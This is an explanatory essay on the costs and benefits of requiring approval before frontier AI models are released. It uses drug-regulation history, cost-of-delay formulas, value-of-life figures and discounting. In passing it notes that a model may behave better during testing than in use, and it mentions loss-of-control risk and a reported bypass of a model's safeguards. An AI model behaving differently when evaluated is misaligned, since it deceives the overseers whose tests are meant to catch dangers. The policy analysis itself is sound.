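# Costs and benefits of approving frontier AI models before release

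## What approval before release means and why it is disputed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means the same model can write prose and code, answer questions about medicine or law, and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job. Pre-deployment approval requires a developer to get consent from an authority, or a body the authority licenses, before releasing such a model. Many countries require similar approval for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and by 2023 researchers were proposing it for frontier AI. The debate intensified in 2026, when Anthropic, a leading developer, built a model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system, according to the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

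The review period is the time between a model being ready for release and the decision to allow or refuse it. During that time the public goes without the model's benefits, but the review may stop a model that would have done great harm. Nobody can observe the same model both with and without a review, so any claim about the value of approval depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the approval rule or with a different one.

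### Approval and the weaker instruments

People often group approval with several weaker instruments that let the developer release a model if the authority does nothing. Under approval, the model stays unreleased until the authority permits its release.

Notification requires a developer to tell the government about a model. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report certain safety-test results. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites it as an example of testing that is not tied to any permission. Under voluntary testing, even reporting is up to the developer. In the United States, a company may submit its model for testing before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, objects that companies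 can leave this arrangement at any time.

In an audit, an outside assessor examines a developer's models or practices and reports on them. The assessor may have no say over release. In a scheme OpenAI proposed in mid-2026, for example, the evaluator cannot block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, combines audits with an emergency power. Government-licensed private assessors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton points out that the bill does not require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released to the public.

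A power of withdrawal applies after release. American drug law began with such a power, in a 1906 act that let the federal government inspect medicines on the market and remove them. Withdrawing an AI model can work while the developer runs it on its own computers and can switch it off. Withdrawal fails once other people have copies of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In February 2023, Meta offered access to the weights of its model LLaMA to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

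### The two errors

An authority that decides on products can err by approving one whose harms exceed its benefits (wrongful approval) or by delaying or refusing one whose benefits exceed its harms (wrongful delay). For a given quality of evidence, a stricter test means fewer wrongful approvals and more wrongful delays.

The victims of a bad product are usually easy to identify. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, mainly for children with strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an approval system for frontier AI, describes how doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, a laboratory identified the poison, and federal inspectors searched the country for the remaining bottles. More than 100 people died. Nobody had approved the drug,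 because the law didn't require approval, but every death could be traced to the poison and the firm that sold it. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and the thalidomide disaster led it to tighten the law in 1962.

While regulators review a useful heart drug, some patients it could have saved die. Their deaths are recorded as heart disease, so the toll of the delay can only be estimated by comparing the actual death rate with what it would have been had the drug been available. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in the newsletter of the technology-policy writer Neil Chilson, calls these victims an "invisible graveyard" and argues that officials lean towards caution because they take the blame for a drug that hurts people and almost none for a drug that comes late. The article's main example is the beta blocker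 propranolol, which American regulators first approved three years after it became available in Europe.

Some victims of delay do know who they are. In 1988, according to the same article, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for access to experimental AIDS drugs. The patients had a diagnosis and could name the treatments they were waiting for. Users of a delayed AI model will seldom be in that position. Most would lose little, spread over many tasks, and the few who lost a great deal, for example through a missed diagnosis, would have no way of knowing it. Some harms from a wrongly approved model would also be hard to trace, since the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

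An authority is also more likely to discover that it was wrong to approve a product than that it was wrong to refuse one, because evidence about a product accumulates once it is on sale, and a refused product yields no such evidence.

### What approval needs in order to work

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell interpret calls for "an FDA for AI" as calls for approval regulation. They define this as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product before some later step, such as selling it, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. The regulator can therefore both require experiments and veto the product, and each power strengthens the other. Firms run the experiments as the regulator prescribes because the results determine whether it uses its veto.

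When firms need approval before release, they test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. Even a firm with profitable products already on sale has reason to behave well, because its future income depends on further approvals. Most of the system's cost comes from the experiments done before the regulator decides, so a law that promises a short review could still be expensive if the tests it requires take long to run.

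According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval before release works for medicines because of conditions that took most of a century to develop. A molecule is clearly defined, and the regulator knows which company is sponsoring it. The likely harms are familiar (liver damage is the standard case), and trials are large enough to estimate how often they occur. Trials are also hard to conceal, and doctors and insurers do much to keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary medicine.

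Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly, partly because the product is hard to define. Developers and users can change what a released model is able to do by retraining it on new data or embedding it in software that lets it act on its own. It is unclear how much a model must change before it counts as a new product that needs a new approval, and how far evidence about one version applies to another. With drugs, by contrast, researchers can combine data from thousands of patients who took the same pill.

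The harms are also uncertain, and Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two levels of uncertainty. At the first, which they take from the economist Frank Knight, one can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. At the second, one cannot even write the list. The usual way to probe a frontier model is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Testers mostly examine scenarios that somebody has already imagined. The stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness and left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

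The risks of AI models also reach people who never chose to use them, whereas most drugs endanger mainly the patient who takes them. Few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but an unapproved AI model is worth stealing, and a rival can build something similar. Harm from a model in one country can spread to others, so lax rules abroad matter far more than they do for medicines. There is also little capacity yet to monitor AI developers. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing on that scale exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its conditions. Five years after its 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

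They stop short of calling approval unworkable. Their claim is that the conditions might not exist yet and that governments can help to create them. Approval would become more plausible if:

- researchers turned today's scattered tests into standard measurements of named risks;
- regulators could detect large training runs, which is feasible because such runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators would notice them;
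- the industry remained a small number of large, well-documented firms;
- the main countries agreed on minimum rules.

Lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could provide experience for a stricter regime to draw on, as the 1906 act did for drugs. Proponents of this approach acknowledge that learning from mistakes is a poor plan if one of the early mistakes is a catastrophe that is hard to recover from.

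Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2024, at least on paper. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training) by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Such thresholds define which firms and training runs fall under the law, but they do not by themselves settle when a modified model counts as a new one, and they do not improve the quality of the tests.

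### The case for approval, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 from universities, think tanks and AI companies, described a licensing option under which a developer would need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely and would have to meet safety standards to keep it. They also considered requiring a licence to develop such a model, because thieves can steal a model before release and because developers use models themselves before or without releasing them publicly. This use is called internal deployment, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover it. The group thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that it could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

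Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now thinks it is time for binding rules. In a June 2026 essay, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that he had earlier favoured transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a premature law might have burdened developers while missing the real dangers. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism.

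As worded, this is a power to stop a release, which is a little weaker than requiring consent before every release, though how much weaker would depend on the statute. Amodei acknowledges that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to judge such trade-offs. Later in the same essay, he complains that drug approval is too slow for the medicines he expects AI to produce.

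At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation based on five principles, including testing and auditing. As Parekh (2026) summarises that principle in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and the government could use a defined administrative process to block a training run as well as a release. Parekh judges that this, together with Amodei's proposed capability thresholds, comes close to a licence to train.

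The outline also contains a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that would apply before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. The waiting period does not concern public release. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

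*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) calls the reception outside Anthropic chilly. Some of the critics Common Dreams quotes find the plan far too weak, including Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control".

Sexton's memo argues that a formal review would make government intervention more orderly. He says the United States already interferes with releases and does it badly. In June 2026, the government used an export-control directive to suspend access to one Anthropic model after another company reported a way around its safeguards, while a comparable OpenAI model stayed on sale. He wants a compulsory review that models must pass before release. He says he is not asking for a standing government veto, though a review that can block a release is hard to describe in any other way. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers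 could run it, and he acknowledges drawbacks to both. Agencies can take years over decisions while developers ship new models every few months, and a White House could abuse a power over releases. Private verifiers would depend on the companies they judge for their income.

### The case against

The most direct objections came in spring 2026, after Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that advanced models might have to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro rejects the comparison. He regards an AI model as an information product, closer to software or publishing than to a drug, and American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards rather than requiring permission beforehand. According to the article in Chilson's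 newsletter, a drug-style approval process for AI might even violate the First Amendment.

Both pieces focus on delay. Castro cites five to nine years for the FAA's safety review of a new aircraft. Chilson's newsletter contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug needs with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". If a model is obsolete in about a year, even a review of a few months takes up much of its useful life, however long drugs take. The comparison with drugs is loose, because the 10 to 15 years run from a drug's discovery to its registration, which includes all the laboratory research and clinical trials. The newsletter adds that a general-purpose model has so many uses that holding one back could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a single disease, and that large companies can survive the paperwork but start-ups and university laboratories cannot.

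Castro doubts that the delay would improve safety much. He expects developers abroad to keep releasing models whose weights anyone can download, so determined attackers would get similar capabilities anyway while American firms bore the burden of the delay. He also thinks the underlying problem in cybersecurity is insecure software, which criminals exploited long before frontier AI.

Castro and Sexton both worry about political misuse, and both cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Castro asks how that dispute would have gone if the government could easily have held up every commercial release by the company. Sexton in effect replies that officials already have that sort of power, and that a statute with published criteria would restrain them. Which of them is right depends on how well the criteria could bind an administration that wanted to ignore them. Both say CAISI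 needs more money. Castro would spend it on testing that stays voluntary, while Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year, up from the current $15 million, and would make the review compulsory.

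## How to count the cost of a delay

What people lose from a review depends on how much better the new model is than the ones they already have, and on how long the rule delays its release. The official length of the review is at best a rough guide to that delay, because part of the wait might have happened without the rule.

### One delayed model

Incremental value is what a new model is worth to users beyond the best model they already have. For a single model:

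cost of delay = incremental value per year × delay in years

Suppose users get $100 billion a year of value from the best existing model and would get $112 billion from the new one. The new model adds $12 billion a year, so a two-month delay costs $2 billion. Counting two months of the full $112 billion would put the cost at almost $19 billion, which is far too high because people keep using the old model while they wait.

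Value to users here means consumer surplus, which is the most that users would pay for a product minus what they do pay. A count for society as a whole adds the developer's profit. Analysts can rarely observe what people would have paid, so they often start from sales. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) did this for drugs in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. Sales figures include production costs, which are not a gain to anyone, and leave out consumer surplus. Revenue is therefore a safe minimum for the total gain only if consumer surplus is at least as large as production costs. In the textbook case of a monopolist with constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve, consumer surplus is half of profit, so revenue is a safe minimum as long as unit costs are below a third of the price. Revenue from a new AI model can also overstate the gain because part of it would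 otherwise have gone to the model it replaces.

The same arithmetic covers harmful products. In the framework of Philipson and colleagues, a drug produces a yearly surplus from approval until it leaves the market. A longer review lowers the drug's total value if the surplus is positive and raises it if the surplus is negative. A refusal counts as a permanent delay. The regulator's net effect is the probability that a product is harmful times the harm avoided, minus the probability that it is valuable times the value lost. Counting wrongful approvals and refusals therefore leaves out the losses from correct decisions that come late.

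Philipson and colleagues assume that each drug is either good in every year or bad in every year. This assumption suits AI less well, because a model could be useful to millions of people every day and also, once, help someone cause a disaster. The yearly surplus from such a model has to be an average over good and bad outcomes, and a small probability of a very large harm can make that average negative.

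### A rule that delays every model

An approval rule would hold up every frontier model, so it is easier to follow the frontier as a whole than to add up models one at a time. Let V(t) be the yearly value of the best model that would be available at time t without the rule, and let d be the delay in years. Under a constant lag, every model arrives later by the same interval, while development continues at its old pace. Users at time t then have the model they would otherwise have had d years earlier. Their yearly loss is:

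V(t) − V(t − d), or roughly growth rate × V(t) × d

Suppose the frontier is worth $100 billion a year and that value has been rising by $40 billion a year, or 40%. With a three-month lag, users have a frontier worth $90 billion a year, so they lose $10 billion a year. The shortcut, 0.4 × $100 billion × 0.25, gives the same answer. If the value compounds continuously at 40% instead of rising linearly, the loss is about $9.5 billion a year, and the difference hardly matters for delays of a few months.

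This agrees with the formula for a single model. If the yearly $40 billion comes from four releases, each worth an extra $10 billion a year, a three-month delay costs $2.5 billion per release, or $10 billion a year for all four.

The loss from delay recurs for as long as the approval rule lasts and the frontier keeps improving. If progress stopped, the frontier of three months ago would be as good as today's, and the loss would vanish. The rapid progress that leads some people to want approval also increases the loss from each month of review.

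All this assumes that the developer can build the next model while the authority examines the last one. Under an accumulating lag, each review also postpones at least some work on the next model, so the delays add up. Suppose a new generation takes twelve months to build and three to review, and work on the next one starts only after the decision. Each generation then takes fifteen months instead of twelve, so the frontier advances at 80% of its old pace. After five years it is a year behind, and users are losing $40 billion a year on the numbers above. After ten years it is two years behind, and the loss is $80 billion a year. If we treat progress as continuous rather than as jumps between releases, the total loss over the decade is about $400 billion, compared with $100 billion under a constant lag. The lag grows faster when development cycles are shorter. If a generation took three months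 to build, the same review would halve the pace of progress, and the frontier would be five years behind after ten years.

A real rule would probably fall between the two. During a review, developers can keep their staff and computers busy and use the model under review internally to help build its successor. They would still lose some revenue and some of what they learn from public use. Delays from the waiting period in Amodei's November outline look more likely to accumulate than delays from a review of public releases, because the waiting period would directly hold up work on the next model.

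At the other extreme, a review can add almost no delay if it runs alongside work that has to happen anyway. Suppose a developer needs eight weeks after training to run its own safety tests, prepare its servers and sign up customers. A six-week review that starts on the same day adds no delay, and a ten-week review adds two weeks. The United States did something similar with COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, when a federal programme paid for mass manufacturing before the regulator had decided. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that at least 14 million doses had gone out across the country by the end of December, less than three weeks after the first authorisation. However, a refusal or a demand for changes can make the preparations worthless. The reviewers also need a model close enough to its final form for their results to apply to the released version.

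### Compared with what?

Both formulas depend on the counterfactual, which cost-benefit analysts call the baseline. Circular A-4, the White House's handbook for federal cost-benefit analysis, gives agencies guidance on choosing it. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, recommends using the status quo unless there is credible evidence that it would change on its own. He complains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often assumed, without sound evidence, that land use around polluted sites would change. His advice is harder to follow for frontier AI, because the status quo already includes a good deal of voluntary testing and may be different in a year.

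The delay, d, is the time the rule adds beyond the testing a developer would have done anyway. If a developer would have spent six weeks testing a model and the rule extends this to eight, d is two weeks. Time spent on extra tests required before the review also counts towards d.

With enough products, statistics can help separate a rule's effect from what would have happened anyway. To estimate the effect of a 1992 law that sped up drug reviews, Philipson and colleagues fitted a model to the approval times of 662 drugs and predicted how long each would have taken without the law. Approval times had already been falling by about 2% a year, so a plain before-and-after comparison would have overstated the law's effect. There are far too few frontier models for this kind of regression, and no two go through the same process.

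Substitutes can raise or lower the estimate. While one company's model is in review, its customers can keep using the old one or move to a rival's, and if the rival's is just as good, they lose very little. But people may also turn to something worse. Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago and a critic of slow drug approval, argues that this happened during the pandemic. Without a vaccine, people relied on precautions that nobody had to prove safe or effective. School districts closed classrooms, and 20% of adults skipped or put off medical appointments for serious problems. Approval can explain only the later months of school closure, however, because most states closed their schools in March 2020, in the same week that Moderna first gave its vaccine to human volunteers. Mulligan also cites a 1981 study in which licensing rules that reduced the number of electricians were associated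 with more accidental electrocutions, apparently because people did their own wiring. The equivalent for AI would be users who download an unreviewed model from abroad because the reviewed one is late.

Approval makes development more expensive, so some products never appear. Philipson and colleagues assume that more drugs would be in development if there were no regulator. Similarly, a start-up might give up on a model for rural clinics because it can't afford the tests. Nobody is waiting for that model, so neither delay formula counts it. After Congress tightened the drug law in 1962, there were drugs that firms never launched, and Mulligan says it is difficult to know which diseases they would have treated. Some of them would have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those off the market.

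A delay postpones most of the benefits it affects, but some are lost for good. A firm that automates its invoices three months late misses three months of savings, then saves as much as it would have without the delay. The loss is permanent if a better model would have caught a patient's tumour in March and it is untreatable by June, or if a small business the model would have saved closes in the meantime. An analyst should estimate how many such cases occur during the delay and count the whole loss for each.

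Whether benefits are postponed or lost also depends on when a product's useful life ends. Philipson and colleagues moved each drug's entire 15-year sales curve to a later date, so the drug kept all its years of sales and the only loss was that they came later. A single AI model held back while its rivals carry on loses part of its useful life. If a better model will replace it on a fixed date a year from now, a three-month review takes away a quarter of that life. If the rule delays the replacement as well, the model keeps its full year, but users are always three months behind.

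Release may not be the step that holds up a model's use. If a hospital switches to new software only in January, a model released in November reaches its patients no later than one released in September, and they lose nothing from the two-month delay. But slow uptake does not always make the loss from a delay small, as Mulligan's reasoning about vaccines shows. When manufacturing, distribution and persuasion each have to wait for the step before, a delay of some months in approval postpones every later stage by about the same number of months. Suppose use of a model climbs for a year and then stays level. A three-month delay makes every point on the climb three months late. By the time use has levelled off, the accumulated loss equals three months of use at the full level, which is much more than three months of the low early use.

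Approval can also increase use. Hospitals and banks might adopt a model that an authority has examined and refuse one that it has not. For the model worth an extra $12 billion a year, a two-month review costs $2 billion at the start. If the review also makes the model 10% more valuable because cautious customers now use it, it adds $1.2 billion a year and takes 20 months after release to pay for itself. A model that lasts only a year would not recover the cost, unless the trust carries over to its successors. This benefit is difficult to measure because an approval requirement usually restricts entry and certifies quality at the same time. Mulligan avoids this problem by studying generic drugs, which are copies of medicines that the FDA has already certified, so the barrier adds little information about whether the drug works.

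Finally, the people who gain are often not the people who are harmed, as when criminals use a coding model to attack a hospital. Cordes (2026) explains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that standard cost-benefit analysis gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it. Many small savings can therefore outweigh a few ruinous losses. An American review would also delay models for users in other countries and might protect people there. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is back in force, agencies should focus on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects elsewhere separately.

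### Putting lives into money

Analysts usually compare deaths with lost sales by using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount that a group of people would together pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation uses that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The VSL measures how people trade money against small risks, not what a family would pay to save a particular person.

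Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary widely. HHS's *Standard RIA Values 2025* (2025), which the US health department uses in its regulatory analyses, gives a VSL of $14.7 million for 2032, with a range of $6.8 million to $22.3 million. Two analysts who agree on how many people died waiting for a delayed model could still differ by a factor of about three on the cost of those deaths.

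Much of the dispute is about age. Many analysts prefer to value each year of life, so that saving a child counts for more than saving a ninety-year-old. Philipson and colleagues valued a life-year at $100,000 to $300,000 and used this to convert money into life-years. A gain of $31 billion equals 310,000 life-years at the lower value and about 103,000 at the higher. Mulligan instead adjusts the VSL, cutting it from $9.8 million to $2.1 million for COVID-19 deaths because the people who died had on average about 4 years of healthy life left, against 19 for the general population. He values the deaths from a six-month delay of the vaccine at $0.47 trillion, which would be about $2.2 trillion without the adjustment. Campaigners have long objected to this way of counting. In *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making*, the Center for Effective Government argued that using life-years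 would tilt decisions against protecting the elderly.

Income causes a similar problem, because richer people will pay more for safety, so a VSL based strictly on willingness to pay would be lower for the poor. Agencies avoid this by using one average for everyone. Viscusi points out that using the average already redistributes, since it is 1.9 times the value for workers at the 10th percentile of income. He therefore opposed a Biden administration plan to give extra weight to benefits for people with low incomes. Cordes was also sceptical, because a weighted result combines whether a rule does more good than harm in total with whether it treats people fairly. He would publish the unweighted result first.

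An agency can also decline to put a money value on lives. In January 2026 the EPA stopped using one for fine particles and ozone and counted only the costs to companies, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). It had previously used about $11.7 million per life. In any comparison of totals, leaving the value out has the same effect as setting it to zero, even if the reason for omitting it is that nobody can know the figure precisely.

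### Discounting later benefits

Discounting gives a cost or benefit less weight the later it occurs. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, gives an example at 7% a year. Discounted to 2024, an ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it starts in 2025, $175 million if it starts in 2026 and $163 million if it starts in 2027.

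There are two common ways to choose the discount rate. One is to use market returns, because money spent on a regulation could have been invested instead. The other is to derive the rate from assumptions about what society should value. Cordes explains that the British government's 3.5% rate consists of 1.5% for simply preferring to have things sooner and 2% for expected economic growth, since people will gain less from an extra pound when they are richer. If AI made the economy grow much faster than 2%, the same formula would produce a much higher rate.

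The White House first recommended a discount rate of 10%, then lowered it to 7% in 1992 while allowing lower rates in some cases. The Biden administration's revision of Circular A-4 set a default of 2%. The Environmental Defense Fund welcomed the revision in *Biden Administration Updates Guidance for Evaluating Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Safeguards* for its emphasis on future generations. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the official reviewers, who were economists, thought the changes to the discount rate, distribution and geographical scope ill-advised. Cordes thought 3% easier to defend as a default, partly because the 2% estimate drew on years in which monetary policy had held interest rates down. Viscusi accepted 2% but wanted results at 3% reported as well. The Trump administration rescinded the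 revision in January 2025. That September, the EPA told users of its air-pollution tool to go back to 3% and 7%, as the watchdog group EDGI noted in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

The choice of discount rate hardly matters for a single model that arrives a few months late, because the whole loss falls within a year or so. It matters a great deal when the lag accumulates, because most of the loss comes late. The $80 billion that users lose in the tenth year of the earlier example is worth about $66 billion today at 2%, $60 billion at 3% and $41 billion at 7%. A higher rate also reduces the estimated benefits of review. Users start to lose on the day a model is held back, but some of the disasters that a review might prevent could be many years away, so they are discounted more heavily.

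## Drug approval before and after 1962, and in other countries

Much of the evidence on the cost of approval comes from drug regulation. In 1962 the United States made its drug law much stricter, while many other countries kept looser rules. Researchers could therefore compare American drugs before and after the change, or compare the United States with those countries. Both comparisons can be used to estimate what would have happened in the United States under the old law, but neither shows it directly.

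### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The 1938 law gave the FDA at most 180 days to object to a new drug on safety grounds. If it did not object, approval was automatic.

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as a sedative with unusually low toxicity, and was eventually sold in more than 40 countries. The FDA received an application for it in 1960, but its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage (Competitive Enterprise Institute, *Deadly Overcaution*). She was still withholding it in 1961, when news came from Europe that mothers who had taken the drug were having babies with severe birth defects. About 10,000 babies worldwide had malformed limbs or other defects. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) estimates that approval in the United States might have added another 10,000 to 19,000.

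Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the 1938 law. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 went much further. They removed the deadline, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Manufacturers had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, meaning that it did what they claimed. They also had to show the FDA their plans for human trials, which the agency could change or stop, and they could advertise only the effects they had proved to the FDA. The average review took seven months in 1962 and thirty months in 1967.

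The effectiveness rule had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety. It came out of hearings on drug prices that Senator Estes Kefauver had begun in 1959. The complaint was that firms patented minor variants of existing drugs and used exaggerated claims to sell them at high prices to doctors, who did not pay the bill. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts, however, that Congress would have acted without the thalidomide scandal.

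Gieringer thinks the FDA was largely lucky. When researchers later gave thalidomide to animals, 13 of 22 experiments showed no defects, including some on the most common laboratory species, so more tests before approval might well have missed the problem. The delay protected Americans because it gave time for evidence to arrive from countries that had not waited. If those countries had been equally cautious, the United States might have had the disaster itself.

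### Peltzman's count of missing drugs

Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied whether consumers had gained from the 1962 law. He focused on new chemical entities, drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody has marketed before. American firms introduced an average of 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many would have appeared under the old law, he assumed that firms want a certain stock of drug formulas, which depends on how big they expect the market to be. They judge this from recent sales of prescriptions and recent spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. In simplified form:

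new drugs this year = a + b × prescriptions sold + c × spending on doctors − k × drugs already introduced

Peltzman used market figures from around two years earlier because a new drug took about two years to develop. He fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962, where it explained 80% of the variation and gave a k of 0.67, meaning that firms closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. Using market figures for the years after 1962, the equation predicted 41 new drugs a year, almost the same as the old average. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of 25 drugs a year, or about 200 by 1970, to the amendments.

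This is a forecast eight years ahead from fifteen observations. The equation also omits the state of science and firms' willingness to take risks. If either changed around 1962, the estimated effect of the law would include the effect of that change.

### What the missing drugs were worth

A fall in the number of new drugs could be a good thing if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman therefore estimated consumer surplus, using records of prescriptions from a panel of pharmacies. For each group of similar drugs, such as painkillers, he compared the share of prescriptions that new drugs had won a year after launch with their price relative to older drugs in the group. With 31 observations from before the law and 27 from after it, he arrived at this demand curve:

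share of prescriptions = 0.350 − 0.187 × relative price − 0.090 (after 1962 only)

At any given relative price, then, new drugs won a share nine percentage points smaller after the law. On a graph, consumer surplus is the triangle between this curve and the price. Before the law, demand would have fallen to zero at 1.87 times the price of older drugs. The actual price was 1.20 times as high, and new drugs had 12.6% of a market worth about $1.22 billion at 1970 values. The surplus was therefore:

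½ × (1.87 − 1.20) × 0.126 × $1.22 billion, or about $52 million a year

The same calculation for the years after the law gives about $10 million. Each year's new drugs were worth $42 million a year less to consumers than before. People keep using a drug for many years, so Peltzman treated the loss as permanent and discounted it at 10%, which gives a loss of $420 million for each year the law was in force.

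How much patients lose when a new drug fails to appear depends heavily on the slope of the demand curve. If they regard new and old drugs as nearly interchangeable, the curve is almost flat and they lose little. Peltzman's data were too noisy to determine the slope. Demand looked quite insensitive to price when he predicted market share from price, but ten times as sensitive when he predicted price from share. He used the midpoint, which he considered cautious because he thought the first estimate was closer to the truth.

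The $420 million also assumes that doctors and patients before 1962 judged new drugs accurately. If they had believed exaggerated claims, part of the measured surplus was not real and some of their spending was wasted. Peltzman reasoned that sales of the older drugs would then have dropped within four years as people found out. Drugs launched in 1960–62 had 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four, with a small fall in relative price. Drugs launched after the law also declined slightly. Even when he attributed the whole difference to earlier ignorance, the waste came to only $0.4 million in the first year. After this correction, the net loss was about $330 million a year if drugs stay useful for 15 years and about $400 million if they stay useful forever.

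### Checking the market against experts

Peltzman called this result startling and tested it against the behaviour of people who should have known more about drugs than the ordinary buyer.

A year after launch, the drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 14.0% of sales in their groups outside hospitals but only 5.6% in hospitals. For drugs launched after the law, both shares were just under 5%. These figures seemed at first to support the law, suggesting that expert hospital committees had recognized and avoided the bad drugs. But three years later, the older drugs' share of hospital sales had doubled to 11.8%, nearly matching their share elsewhere. Peltzman found this hard to explain and suggested that hospital committees were slow or afraid of publicity.

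He then looked at the lists of drugs that two states would pay for under their public-assistance programmes. If many drugs from before 1962 were useless, expert panels should have left out a larger share of them than of later drugs. Illinois listed 31% of the drugs introduced in 1946–62 and 27% of those introduced in 1964–70. California listed 43% and 29%.

The best evidence for the law came from the American Medical Association's published ratings. Peltzman read them as harshly as he could and classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He estimated that $17.3 million a year was wasted on such drugs before the law and $3.4 million after it, but the waste was about a third of the surplus from new drugs in both periods. He concluded that the law had reduced the number of bad drugs only by reducing the number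 of all new drugs, and that an arbitrary quota would have done about as well.

His final estimate for 1970 is a loss of $300–400 million a year in surplus, plus another $50 million because older drugs faced less competition and cost slightly more. He then subtracts the money saved on useless drugs, which is trivial when estimated from market data and $100–150 million when estimated from the medical association's ratings. Less than half of that higher figure remains once he allows for doctors gradually abandoning the bad drugs. The net loss is equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

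This figure leaves out drug disasters and major medical advances. Peltzman covered both in a longer study. Gieringer reports that Peltzman estimated the cost of delaying the most valuable drugs at another $200 million and the benefit of fewer drug injuries at less than $50 million.

### The objections to Peltzman

The number of new drugs introduced each year was already falling before the 1962 amendments, from 63 in 1959 to 27 in the year before they passed. Peltzman replies that his equation accounts for nearly all of that fall and predicts a gradual recovery to more than 40 a year. But the recovery is only a prediction, so his reply depends on the assumption that market size still determined the number of new drugs.

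The thalidomide scandal also happened at almost the same time as the law. Gieringer thinks part of the fall in new drugs was a voluntary response by drug companies to a more frightened public. Comparing the years before and after 1962 cannot separate the effect of the scandal from that of the law. The economist Steven Wiggins later avoided this problem by using only data from the 1970s, and he still estimated that regulation had cut the rate of new drugs by 60%.

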